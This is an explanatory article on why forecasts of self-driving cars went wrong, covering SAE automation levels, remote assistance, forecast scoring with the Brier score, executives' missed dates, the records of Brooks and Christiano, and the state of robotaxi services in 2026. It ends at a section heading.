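# Why experts misjudged when cars would drive themselves: forecasting errors on hard perception and autonomy problems

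## Driving automation and the measurement of forecasts

Driving automation is the use of sensors, computers and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle, continuously and in traffic. Engineers have worked on it since at least the 1980s. Forecasting became unusually public in the 2010s, when car makers, technology companies and academics named years, often 2020 or close to it, by which cars would drive themselves. Those years passed with people still driving almost every car. Driverless taxis arrived later and now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so anyone who had concluded that they never would was also wrong. Who forecast well depends on exactly what the cars had to do and how predictions are scored, and people on both sides of the argument have often left both vague.

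### The parts of the driving task

Engineers usually split the software of an automated car into perception, prediction, planning and control. For example, a car might be moving along a town street at 30 miles an hour behind a cyclist who is riding close to the kerb. A parked van blocks her way a little further on.

Perception turns the raw output of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene, for example a stationary van and a cyclist 25 metres ahead moving at about a third of the car's speed. Some of what matters is only indirectly visible, such as whether the van is parked or waiting to pull out, and whether someone behind its wheel might open the door. The van also hides a stretch of pavement from which a child could step.

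The software predicts what other road users will do over the next few seconds. A cyclist behind a van will probably swing out around it, but she may brake instead, so the software gives a probability to each of several paths she could take. She will also pull out sooner if the car leaves her room, so the software cannot finish predicting her path before it plans the car's own.

Planning chooses the car's path and speed. For example, the car might stay behind a cyclist, or cross the centre line to pass her with a wide gap if the oncoming lane is empty. Control turns that path into steering, braking and motor power, making corrections many times a second. An error in an early stage can carry through to the later stages, so if perception misses the cyclist, the car may hit her even when control follows the planned path perfectly.

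The number of possible traffic situations grows quickly as traffic gets denser. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (Perrone, 2024) assumes 50 moving road users around a busy junction, describes each by ten quantities with a hundred possible values apiece, and calculates (100^10)^50 = 10^1000 possible arrangements. Nobody could list that many situations in advance and write a response to each. No program searches all of them, however, and most are irrelevant. Perrone, who runs a driving-automation company, cuts the computing load by large factors with shortcuts such as modelling distant vehicles coarsely.

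### Who is driving

SAE International, an association of engineers that writes technical standards, publishes the standard vocabulary for dividing the work of driving between person and machine. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually cite as J3016, sorts automated features into six levels.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Dealing with a failure | Operating domain |
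|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | Human and system share | Human | Human | Limited |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Human, on request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, although SAE uses that name only for Level 1 and calls the pair "driver support". The system steers, brakes or does both, while a human must supervise and remains responsible, however little they touch the wheel. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over when the system requests it. Driverless operation, in which nobody in the car is responsible for taking over, requires Level 4 or 5. At these levels, the system must bring the car to a safe stop without help if something breaks.

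A system's operating domain, listed in the last column of the table, matters more for forecasting than its level number. The domain is the set of places, roads, weather, hours and speeds for which engineers designed the system, such as a military base in daylight at no more than 25 miles an hour. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, so a forecast of "Level 4 by 2020" that gave no operating domain was already true when it was made.

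An outsider also cannot check a car's automation level by testing it, because the manufacturer assigns the level according to what the finished product is meant to do. A prototype with an engineer at the wheel, ready to take over, still counts as Level 4 if the finished product is meant to be Level 4.

Driverless cars also rely on people elsewhere. Remote assistance is advice that a remote person gives when the car's software requests it. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and an assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and instructs the system to proceed. SAE does not count remote driving, in which a person elsewhere steers and brakes in real time, as automation. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company in the Google group, says it uses only remote assistance. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. Waymo's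 *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that the software can reject the advice and that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars.

Seventy people cannot be steering 3,000 cars, so the company's account is hard to doubt on that point. The safety engineer Koopman makes a narrower objection in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. An assistant who tells the car the colour of a traffic light is reading the road, which is part of driving, so the car has arguably dropped to Level 2 for some tens of seconds. How much this matters depends on how often it happens, which the companies do not publicise. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Brooks (2026) reports a belief that requests come every few miles. Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week, so a request every four miles would mean one for each assistant about every 40 seconds, day and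 night. That rate seems high, but the staffing figures do not rule it out.

Brooks also describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars requested confirmation at so many dark traffic lights that a backlog of requests built up and stationary cars blocked intersections.

### One phrase, five forecasts

Suppose that somebody said in 2016 that there would be "self-driving cars by 2020". The speaker could have meant any of these:

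1. A buyer can get a car that steers and brakes on a motorway while she supervises it.
2. Companies are testing cars on public roads that they intend to be driverless, with an engineer at the wheel.
3. Anybody in some part of one city can hail a taxi with no one at the wheel.
4. A private buyer can get a car that needs no driver on any road where an ordinary person could drive.
5. Driverless cars carry a large share of all traffic.

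Supervised motorway driving and road tests were already under way when the speaker made the claim, so it was trivially true if it meant either of those. If it meant driverless taxis, the result is close. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, which meets the deadline if "by 2020" means by the end of that year but not if it means by the start. The claim was clearly wrong if it meant private cars that can drive themselves anywhere, or self-driving cars making up a large share of traffic, since neither has happened yet.

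SAE International advises against the word "self-driving" because people apply it to cars with no driver present, to cars whose occupants are not driving, and to cars that automate any part of the driving. The usual meaning has also changed. According to Brooks, people first pictured a family car that took its owner wherever she told it to go, and now they picture a taxi service. A company that promised the family car but delivered only the taxi service can therefore appear to have kept its promise.

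### How to score a forecast

The remedy is a resolution criterion, a stated condition for judging whether a prediction came true, but a good one is hard to write. On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions for several versions of a driverless taxi service, including one with fixed pick-up points in a major American city no earlier than 2021 and one with free choice of pick-up and drop-off within a restricted area no earlier than 2032. He concedes that by the start of 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like the 2032 version. He still declines to mark himself wrong, because humans assist the cars, and he has added a category called "hemming and hawing" for such cases. His criterion specified a "driverless" service but didn't say whether the cars could receive remote advice. Under SAE's definitions they can, which makes his prediction too pessimistic by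 years.

"No earlier than 2032" is also an odd claim to score because only an early arrival can refute it, whereas only a late one can refute "by 2020". A date alone is ambiguous, since "2020" might be the speaker's best guess, a target for the engineering team, or a year by which she feels nearly certain the cars will arrive. A forecast in probabilities avoids this ambiguity by stating how likely arrival is by each date, such as 10% by 2020, 50% by 2027 and 90% by 2045.

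Probabilities can then be judged as a set. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. One miss is very weak evidence of poor calibration, because events with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten.

Forecasts of dates can go wrong in two ways. Optimistic bias is a systematic tendency to name dates that are too early. Overprecision is giving ranges that are too narrow for what the forecaster knows, wherever they are centred. Suppose an analyst forecasts ten product launches and gives each a range of years that she is 80% sure contains the launch. About eight launches should fall within their ranges, but only five do. If the other five all came late, she has an optimistic bias, and moving her ranges later would help. If three came late and two came early, moving all the ranges in one direction won't fix the problem, and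 she needs wider ones. A sceptic who was 95% sure in 2018 that no driverless taxi would take paying passengers before 2050 was also overprecise, but erred towards dates that were too late.

Calibration is harder to measure for forecasts about self-driving cars because many of them concern much the same event. Forecasts about ten unrelated product launches give ten pieces of evidence, but if twenty executives all said "2020" about the same technology, their joint failure counts for little more than one miss.

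The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, puts a number on a probability forecast. For a single event it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and the score for several forecasts is the average. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. In the following invented example, three people judge whether a driverless taxi service will open in a certain city by the end of 2019, and whether it will by the end of 2024. It opens in 2022.

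| Forecaster | By 2019 (did not happen) | By 2024 (happened) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 90%, scores 0.81 | 99%, scores 0.0001 | 0.41 |
| Moderate | 40%, scores 0.16 | 75%, scores 0.0625 | 0.11 |
| Sceptic | 2%, scores 0.0004 | 5%, scores 0.9025 | 0.45 |

In 2020 the sceptic seemed to be the best forecaster of the three, but by 2024 she had the worst record. Squaring the errors penalises confident mistakes heavily, whether the forecaster was too optimistic or too pessimistic. It also makes the ranking depend heavily on the choice of questions. If the 2019 question had been the only one, the sceptic would have ranked above the enthusiast.

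### What a forecaster can get wrong

A forecaster can miss a date for several reasons, and the missed date alone isn't enough to tell which. She may have misjudged how hard the technical problem was, for instance by underestimating how often a van hides a child. She may have been right about the engineering but misjudged how long deployment would take, since a company whose cars can drive themselves still has to build vehicles, get permits, open depots and hire staff. Or both estimates may have been reasonable best guesses, but she was far too confident in them.

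Brooks thinks people constantly confuse the first two. He argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy each move at their own speed, but observers treat those speeds as the same. Los Angeles has a small example of a delay that is purely about deployment. Waymo's taxis cover much of the city but cannot serve its international airport. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), an airport representative had tied their admission to the completion of an automated train that is itself years late. Better perception would not shorten that delay. In other places, deployment is harder to separate from technical progress, because moving into a snowy city widens the operating domain and so reopens the technical question.

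A single forecast date can hide how much it depends on uncertain inputs, as a calculation by Perrone shows. He estimates that planning in dense traffic requires a thousand times the computing power that cars had in 2024. Closing that gap takes about ten doublings, which would take 25 years at his assumed rate of one every two and a half years, but 15 years at one every 18 months, the fast end of the usual range for Moore's law (the long-run trend in chip density). The factor of a thousand is also open to doubt, because driverless taxis were already operating in San Francisco with the computers of the day.

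### From research vehicles to taxis

University and industry groups in Germany and the United States built the first modern computer-driven road vehicles in the 1980s, and the American defence research agency DARPA ran a series of driving contests in the 2000s. In 2009 Google started the project that later became Waymo. Waymo offered driverless rides first in the Phoenix suburbs, then in San Francisco from 2022 and Los Angeles from 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times. Its main rival in San Francisco was Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. General Motors suspended Cruise's service in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and disbanded it in December 2024, according to Brooks. By August 2026, driverless taxis were everyday technology in some big American cities, according to *Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske, 2026). Waymo's head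 of product management told Domonoske that the driverless future had arrived but was "just not everywhere yet". Amazon's subsidiary Zoox had just been approved for commercial service, and Tesla was still running pilot programmes.

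## The dated predictions and how they turned out

Between 2012 and 2019, senior people at Google, Tesla, several car makers and the large American ride-hailing firms made dated promises about self-driving cars. The table lists statements specific enough to score, plus one from 2025. "Missed" means that the promised thing did not exist by the stated date, even if it did later.

| Who | When and where | Promise | By when | Outcome |
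|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google | September 2012, at the signing of California's law on self-driving cars | "Ordinary people" will be able to experience the cars | 2017 | Arguable. Selected families near Phoenix got rides from April 2017, with an engineer at the wheel |
| Carlos Ghosn, head of Nissan | August 2013, company announcement | Commercially viable autonomous driving in several models | 2020 | Missed. Nissan sold driver assistance |
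| Chris Urmson, head of Google's car project | March 2015, TED talk | His eldest son, then 11, will not need a driving licence | Late 2019 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla | December 2015, interview with Fortune | Complete autonomy in about two years | End of 2017 | Missed. Drivers still had to supervise |
| Musk | January 2016, on Twitter | An owner in Los Angeles can summon a car from New York | About January 2018 | Missed |
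| BMW, with Intel and Mobileye | July 2016, joint announcement | Fully automated driving in series production | 2021 | Missed. BMW began selling a Level 3 feature in Germany in 2024 |
| Mark Fields, head of Ford | August 2016, company announcement | Taxis with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial service | 2021 | Missed. Ford closed down the work in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, co-founder of Lyft | September 2016, essay on Medium | Autonomous cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Missed |
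| Zimmer | The same essay | Private car ownership all but ends in major US cities | 2025 | Missed |
| Musk | October 2016, press call | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York without a single touch | End of 2017 | Missed |
| General Motors | November 2017, investor presentation | Driverless taxis at commercial scale in dense cities | 2019 | Missed. Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
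| Waymo | March 2018, announcement with Jaguar | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | Missed. In November 2026 Waymo gave over half a million trips a week |
| Musk | April 2019, investor event | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed. Tesla's taxi service opened in 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |
| Musk | October 2025 | 500 Tesla taxis in Austin | End of 2025 | Missed. By November, Brooks reports, he spoke of doubling a fleet of 30 |

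Uber showed its expectations in November 2017 by agreeing to buy up to 24,000 Volvos between 2019 and 2021 and fit them with its own driving software. It still had not opened a driverless service in December 2020, when it agreed to hand its self-driving division to Aurora, a start-up.

Most of the misses were large. General Motors came closest, about two and a half years late and in only one city. Before 2020, Musk never predicted a date more than about two years away. In 2015 he expected complete autonomy in 2017, and in 2019 he expected a million robotaxis in 2020, so after four years of work his estimate of the time remaining had fallen by only about a year.

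Brin's prediction could be judged correct on a generous reading, because members of the public did ride in Google's cars within five years, though with an engineer ready to take over. Zimmer's promises also depended on somebody building and paying for the cars, so even perfect software in 2018 would not have put most Lyft passengers in driverless cars by 2021.

Some of these statements are targets. Urmson said that his team was "committed to making sure" his son never needed the licence, and Musk called the cross-country drive a goal. People may name a target for reasons other than believing they will meet it, but these dates were public and specific, so they can be scored like any others.

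### Brooks's tally and the meaning of "driverless"

Brooks keeps a separate list of twenty predictions that major executives made around 2017. By his scorecard of 1 January 2026, the dates for eighteen had passed, some by seven years. He counts none as having come true, either on time or late.

In the Hacker News thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a commenter called bhelkey disputes his scoring, accusing him of "rules lawyering" for refusing to call Waymo and Zoox self-driving because people occasionally help the cars. The commenter cites California's figures for 2024, when Waymo drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement and Zoox about 28,000. A disengagement is an occasion during testing when the software stops driving or a test driver takes over. The figures don't settle the dispute, because they may not include cases where a car asks a remote assistant for advice.

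A more relevant number comes from the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the taxi services. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives Waymo's reported total for the state as 161,824 stops with remote assistance over 33.3 million miles between July and September 2026. That is about four stops per hundred rides, or one every 206 miles, the same rate per mile as in the previous quarter. Stops were far less frequent than the request every few miles that Brooks had heard of, although the count may leave out questions that an assistant answers while the car is moving.

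In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks complains about more than the number of requests. He counts three groups of people who support Waymo's cars: customer agents whom passengers can call, assistants who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers who go out to shut a door left open. He also describes an incident on his own street in November 2025, when an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out. Brooks stood in its way each time. After a long pause, the car turned round and left. Brooks infers that a person had finally told it where to go, and he thinks any human driver would have worked that out unaided.

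That is a fair criticism of the car's judgement, but SAE's definitions allow a driverless car to take such advice.

Relaxing Brooks's rule to allow remote assistance turns none of the missed deadlines in the table above into successes. It could make a prediction on his list correct only if the date fell after Waymo's public opening in October 2020 and the wording allowed Waymo's service to count. Waymo's taxis do not fulfill a promise that Ford or BMW would sell something. The relaxed rule does change which of the promised developments have happened by now. The driverless taxis in a dense city that General Motors promised, for instance, count as having arrived late, whereas Brooks's rule excludes them. His count of missed dates is therefore fairly robust, but his further claim that nothing on the list has happened even now depends much more on whether remote assistance is allowed.

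### Scoring the sceptics

The definition matters much more for Brooks's own forecasts of January 2018, in most of which he predicted that something would not happen before a given year.

| Brooks's forecast | Date | Excluding services with remote assistance | Including them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points | Not before 2021 | Right so far | Right if Phoenix's suburbs, which had a service in October 2020, do not count as a major city |
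| Such services in 10 major US cities | Not before 2025 | Right so far | Right |
| Free choice of pick-up and drop-off within a limited area | Not before 2032 | Open | Wrong by about eight years |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Open | Open, probably right |
| Service on every street of Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | Not before 2035 | Open | Open |
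| A major city bars parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | Between 2027 and 2031 | Open | Open, and Brooks now thinks 2031 too early |

Brooks's ten-city forecast did well. Waymo reached its tenth market in February 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Brooks had also imagined that people would drive the same cars at other times, which has not happened. The looser reading ignores this, so it is generous to the technology.

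Brooks did better than the executives on either reading. But the forecast that fails under the looser reading is the important one, because a taxi is useful when riders can choose where in the service area to be picked up and dropped off. Brooks concedes that Waymo was offering roughly that in San Francisco by January 2025. A city planner who relied on his forecast would have been misled as badly as one who relied on General Motors, but would have expected the service too late rather than too early.

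In the summer of 2026, Brooks relaxed his rule for only one forecast. He announced that he would count services with remote assistance towards the fifty cities, since the world had "changed out from under" him, and then declared that forecast safe eighteen months early. The same concession would make his 2032 forecast wrong if he applied it there, and he leaves that forecast open.

His argument about the fifty cities is also weaker than it looks. He expected Waymo to finish 2026 with ten cities and said it would then have to quintuple in a year. By November it was in about fifteen metropolitan areas, and service in one area can count as several cities. Mesa and Chandler, for example, are both near Phoenix and both among the hundred most populous American cities. Waymo still looks unlikely to reach fifty before 2028, but it would need to grow by much less than fivefold.

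In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real service, and that taxis without a steering wheel were "years away from any realistic deployment". Eight months later, in September, Tesla put such a car, the Cybercab, into service in Austin. It is debatable whether a few hundred of them amount to a realistic deployment, but Brooks, who had been right to doubt Musk's dates for a decade, seems to have been a little too sceptical this time.

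### What Urmson said

In March 2015 Urmson was aiming to have self-driving cars ready by his son's sixteenth birthday. A year later, at South by Southwest in Austin, he told the audience that newspapers gave conflicting answers, "maybe it's three years, maybe it's thirty years". His own answer was "it's a bit of both", though people often cite him as the insider who went from predicting a few years to predicting several decades.

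He explained that the technology would come first to places with good weather and easy roads, then to harder ones as the engineers gained confidence, so the three-year and thirty-year figures in his March 2016 forecast applied to different operating domains. The three-year figure pointed to March 2019, nineteen months before Waymo opened to the public in the wide, dry suburbs of Phoenix. The thirty-year figure runs to 2046. By April 2019, when he was running Aurora, he expected small deployments of hundreds or perhaps thousands of vehicles within about five years, and a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years.

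The reversal is smaller than usually described. He dropped the idea that one date could cover all driving, and his later statements have held up better than almost any others from inside the industry. They are also vaguer, since he gave a range of three to thirty years, which is hard to get wrong, and attached no probabilities to it.

### What surveys found

Executives who speak at launches are an unusual sample of experts. In surveys, a wider group answered the same question more cautiously.

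In July 2014, two years after Brin's five-year promise and a year after Nissan's, researchers asked a few hundred attendees at the Automated Vehicles Symposium, a specialist conference in California, when they would trust a fully robotic car to take their children to school. More than half said 2030 at the earliest, about a fifth said not before 2040, and roughly one in ten said never. Trusting a car with one's children is a stricter condition than the existence of a service, so the answers do not predict when the first driverless taxi would arrive, but they suggest that many specialists never shared the timetable that made the headlines. Since 2025, parents in Phoenix have been able to set up Waymo accounts for teenagers to ride alone, so some of those specialists may turn out to have been too pessimistic.

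*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known survey of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. One question was when truck driving would be fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption". The median respondent gave even odds of this happening by about 2027.

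That date has not arrived, so nobody can yet say whether the prediction was right. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks in May 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. Runs on one motorway corridor don't meet the definition. The date is also a median, so even a well-calibrated group should see about half of such dates pass without the event.

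The wording of the questions strongly affects the answers. In the same survey, the median wait was 45 years for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 122 years for the automation of every occupation, which is nearly the same thing. Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in 2023, with 2,778. Between those two rounds, the median date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. The truck-driving date of 2027 may be steadier because it concerns a much more concrete job, but a differently phrased question might still have produced a noticeably different year, so 2027 may not accurately reflect what AI researchers believed.

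### Where driverless taxis stood in November 2026

Waymo has by far the largest American service. It covers 15 metropolitan areas by one count (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*) and 13 operating areas by the company's own (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*). It had five at the end of 2025. In one week of October it added nearly 250 square miles across five of its markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Recall filings from that November cover 4,488 vehicles, according to the forecasting service FutureSearch (2026), and more than 1,000 cars operate in Los Angeles alone (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*).

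Nobody sits at the wheel during these rides. Waymo announced 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, twice as many as the previous April, and in mid-November it was still saying "over half a million". California's regulator publishes more exact data for that state, from which Hubbard calculates about 357,000 rides a week in September, a record but only 8% above the peak in April. Nearly half of the miles Waymo drove there over the summer were without a passenger, up from 41% in the spring.

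Waymo's cars also now drive on fewer types of road. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways after they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. The company then stopped freeway rides in every market that had them, though rides on ordinary streets continue. It had already paused freeway rides once that year, in May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department as saying that the latest incidents came after Waymo had made its corrections.

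Tesla's position is harder to establish, because its cars have carried passengers both with and without an employee on board. In August 2026, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported only that the Austin fleet appeared to be driving without supervision. Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, reports that by November Tesla was serving eight cities in Texas and Florida, as well as the San Francisco Bay Area, where California still requires a supervising driver. Texas lists 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos as registered for driverless operation, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a registered car may not be carrying passengers. Distance is a better measure of scale. Tesla reports that its cars drove 608,130 miles without a safety monitor between January and October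 in Dallas, its second-busiest city on that measure, a distance Waymo covers in California in under two days.

Tesla has also invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus a monthly subscription, with deliveries due in December in five Texas cities. If the cars arrive and work, private buyers will own cars with no steering wheel. That would be the closest thing yet to the family car originally promised, though only in a few cities.

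Zoox, which is much smaller, runs purpose-built cars without steering wheels in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In the summer of 2026, Brooks still considered it "not really available to the public".

Chinese firms operate on a scale comparable to the American ones, so a count of American cities alone understates how far the technology has spread. Baidu's driverless-taxi service, Apollo Go, had a presence in 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter, according to 杨's account of Baidu's results, *百度Q3财报* (2026). Waymo drove about 54 million kilometres in California in the same quarter. Apollo Go's cars are still on trial in some cities, such as London, but carry passengers with no human driver in others, including Shenzhen and Dubai. The start-up Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and a connected service area of more than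 1,000 square kilometres in Guangzhou, according to its quarterly filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Pony AI, 2026). The filing also reports that insuring one of its newest cars costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver.

Several forecasts fall due within weeks. Pony.ai aims to have 3,500 cars by the end of 2026, which means adding about 730 in three months. Waymo aims to provide a million paid rides a week by the same date. Its weekly rides took eleven months to double from 250,000 to 500,000, and the target allowed nine months for them to double again. Ridership in California has hardly grown since spring, so most of the extra rides would have to come from other states. The suspension of freeway driving also makes long trips slower everywhere.

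FutureSearch thinks a million rides is very unlikely. It expects Alphabet, Waymo's parent, to report about 650,000 at its results early in 2027, and gives only a one-in-ten chance of a figure above 880,000. Its page appears to be machine-written, so its reasoning deserves some caution. Missing the target with 650,000 rides would be a different kind of failure from Musk's million robotaxis, because Waymo's service exists and the error would be about how fast it grows.

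### Delays with other causes

Defenders of the early dates can argue that the engineering was nearly on schedule and that other things caused the delay. For some deadlines, this argument has some merit.

The pandemic is the clearest example of an outside cause of delay. Waymo suspended its Phoenix service in March 2020, and Ford postponed its 2021 launch to 2022, citing the pandemic as a reason. These delays were short and came too late to explain most of the early failures. Musk's deadlines of 2017 and 2018 had passed before the virus was known, and so had Urmson's. General Motors abandoned its 2019 target in July of that year.

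Regulation has slowed particular services, but the experience of states with light rules suggests it was not the main obstacle. Tesla has expanded fastest in Texas and Florida, where the rules are lighter, and Waymo needed California's approval in August 2026 before it could spread across 18 counties. But Arizona's governor invited companies to test self-driving cars in 2015, and Texas barred its cities from writing their own rules for them in 2017. If permission had been the main obstacle, driverless taxis would probably have become common in Phoenix and Austin soon afterwards. Instead, Waymo took until 2020 to open to the public in a corner of the Phoenix area, and Tesla's Austin service started in 2025 with employees on board. Some regulation, such as the freeway ban, is also a response to technical failure and should not be counted as a separate cause of delay.

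Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and Ford's chief executive said at the time that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off. Delays drove investors away, and the loss of funding caused further delays. Brooks notes that every company to run a driverless taxi service in the United States without a crew had a very large corporation behind it. He expects that if Waymo and Zoox both failed, nobody else could raise enough money to continue, however good the technology was.

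The causes of Cruise's failure are hard to separate. It was the first company with a regular driverless service in the middle of a major American city. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian because it had failed to recognise where she was, which is a perception error. But California suspended Cruise's permits partly because the company had not been open with officials about the dragging, and Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxis after spending more than $10 billion, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Waymo, working on the same streets under the same regulators, opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024.

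## Public statements, private doubts and the selection of forecasters

The missed dates came from a handful of companies, mostly from their leaders, so they are a poor guide to what informed people believed. There is little evidence of what engineers and researchers privately thought, but most of it, including the 2014 symposium survey, suggests later dates than those in the headlines. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who lost a series of bets on driverless taxis, thinks the usual story of wildly optimistic experts is wrong.

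### Christiano's bets

Christiano began betting at even odds in early 2016 that driverless ride-hailing would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets, because nearly everyone he talked to disagreed with him. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016 but had lowered it to below 50% by 2018.

He had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject. He argued in general terms that seven years is a long time and that people were too confident when they extrapolated from what the cars could not yet do. Most of the people he consulted, in technology firms and universities, thought 50% was too high. The three who worked on self-driving cars called it crazy.

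He lost by a wide margin. When the bets came due, he thought only Phoenix clearly met the standard. A generous count that includes Cruise's waiting-list services and the cities where Cruise had only announced plans comes to about eight cities.

Christiano says the evidence for wild optimism comes down to company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk. He concedes that he should have given the sceptics more weight, and says that with the same evidence he would now answer 30% to 40%. But he thinks 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. Under the Brier score, that is true if the right probability was about 35%.

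| Probability given in 2016 | Actual score (it did not happen) | Expected score if the true chance was 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.29 |

On the actual outcome, Christiano's 60% scored worse than a 50% guess, and the 10% he calls unreasonable scored best. The last column shows the average score each answer would earn if history could run many times with a 35% chance of success. On that measure 10% and 60% are equal, because each is 25 points from 35%. Christiano's claim therefore holds if the right probability was 35%, the middle of his revised range, but a single outcome cannot show that it was. He gave the 30% after he knew the result, so it doesn't count as a forecast. His dozen bets all depended on much the same event, so they count as little more than one miss.

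Christiano's evidence about other people is also slight. Even if only half the engineers in the industry had thought 50% too high, there would have been a one-in-eight chance that three picked at random would all say so. His three were not picked at random, and he was recalling their views years later. The bets are better evidence, because someone who bets against an event at even odds presumably thinks it less likely than not. But an engineer who agreed with Christiano had no reason to bet against him, so the bets could identify only sceptics.

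He asked about ten cities. Someone could reject the ten-city prediction and still have expected a first service by 2020, which is roughly what happened near Phoenix. But that person could hardly have believed John Zimmer's promise that autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides by 2021.

### His forecast of July 2023

After losing, Christiano gave a new median of about two and a half years, or the end of January 2026, for when a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in 10 of the 50 largest American cities. He was not confident in the number. He had first written two years, changed it within a minute, and said he knew nothing about the field beyond the public announcements.

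Waymo served only five areas at the start of that January, two of them through Uber's app, according to Geo News' *Waymo robotaxi's availability, expansion to more states, and new features*. EVMagz reports that Miami opened during the month. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) then announced four new cities on one day in February and put the total at ten metropolitan areas.

That total isn't enough to judge the forecast. It includes Orlando, which is not among the fifty largest cities. CBS News' *Waymo's driverless taxis are now available in Dallas* reports that only "select riders" there received an invitation, and the same was true in the other three cities. The table gives both dates for Waymo's larger cities.

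| City | Invited riders | Open to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | Before 2026 | Before 2026 |
| Miami | January 2026 | April 2026 |
| Nashville | April 2026 | By early July 2026 |
| Dallas | February 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| Houston | February 2026 | By late September 2026 |
| San Antonio | February 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| San Diego | September 2026 | 14 October 2026 |

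Waymo's *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026) covers the Miami opening, and its *From the road* (2026) covers the one in Dallas. Waymo (2026) and a separate Waymo notice cover Nashville and Houston, and an October Waymo notice covers San Antonio and San Diego. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) describes San Diego's earlier stage, a gradual opening that also included Denver and Tampa.

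Waymo reached its tenth large city, Nashville, in April if services limited to invited riders count, and on 14 October if anyone must be able to hail a car. These dates count metropolitan areas. Counting city governments instead adds Mesa and San Jose, which are large enough to qualify and are reached by Waymo's Phoenix and Bay Area services. The tenth city then comes in February if invited riders count, and by early August if the service must be open to anyone. Including Zoox and Tesla could only make these dates earlier.

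So the median was between one and nine months too early, a small error over thirty months. Rodney Brooks did much better than Christiano on the 2016 question but much worse on how soon passengers would be able to choose their destination. Christiano's 2023 forecast was easier, though, because he was predicting the spread of a service that already existed. He also gave a median of three and a half years, or early 2027, for a harder test that requires the cars to be able to handle more than half of a city's commutes.

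### Who becomes an expert, and who answers

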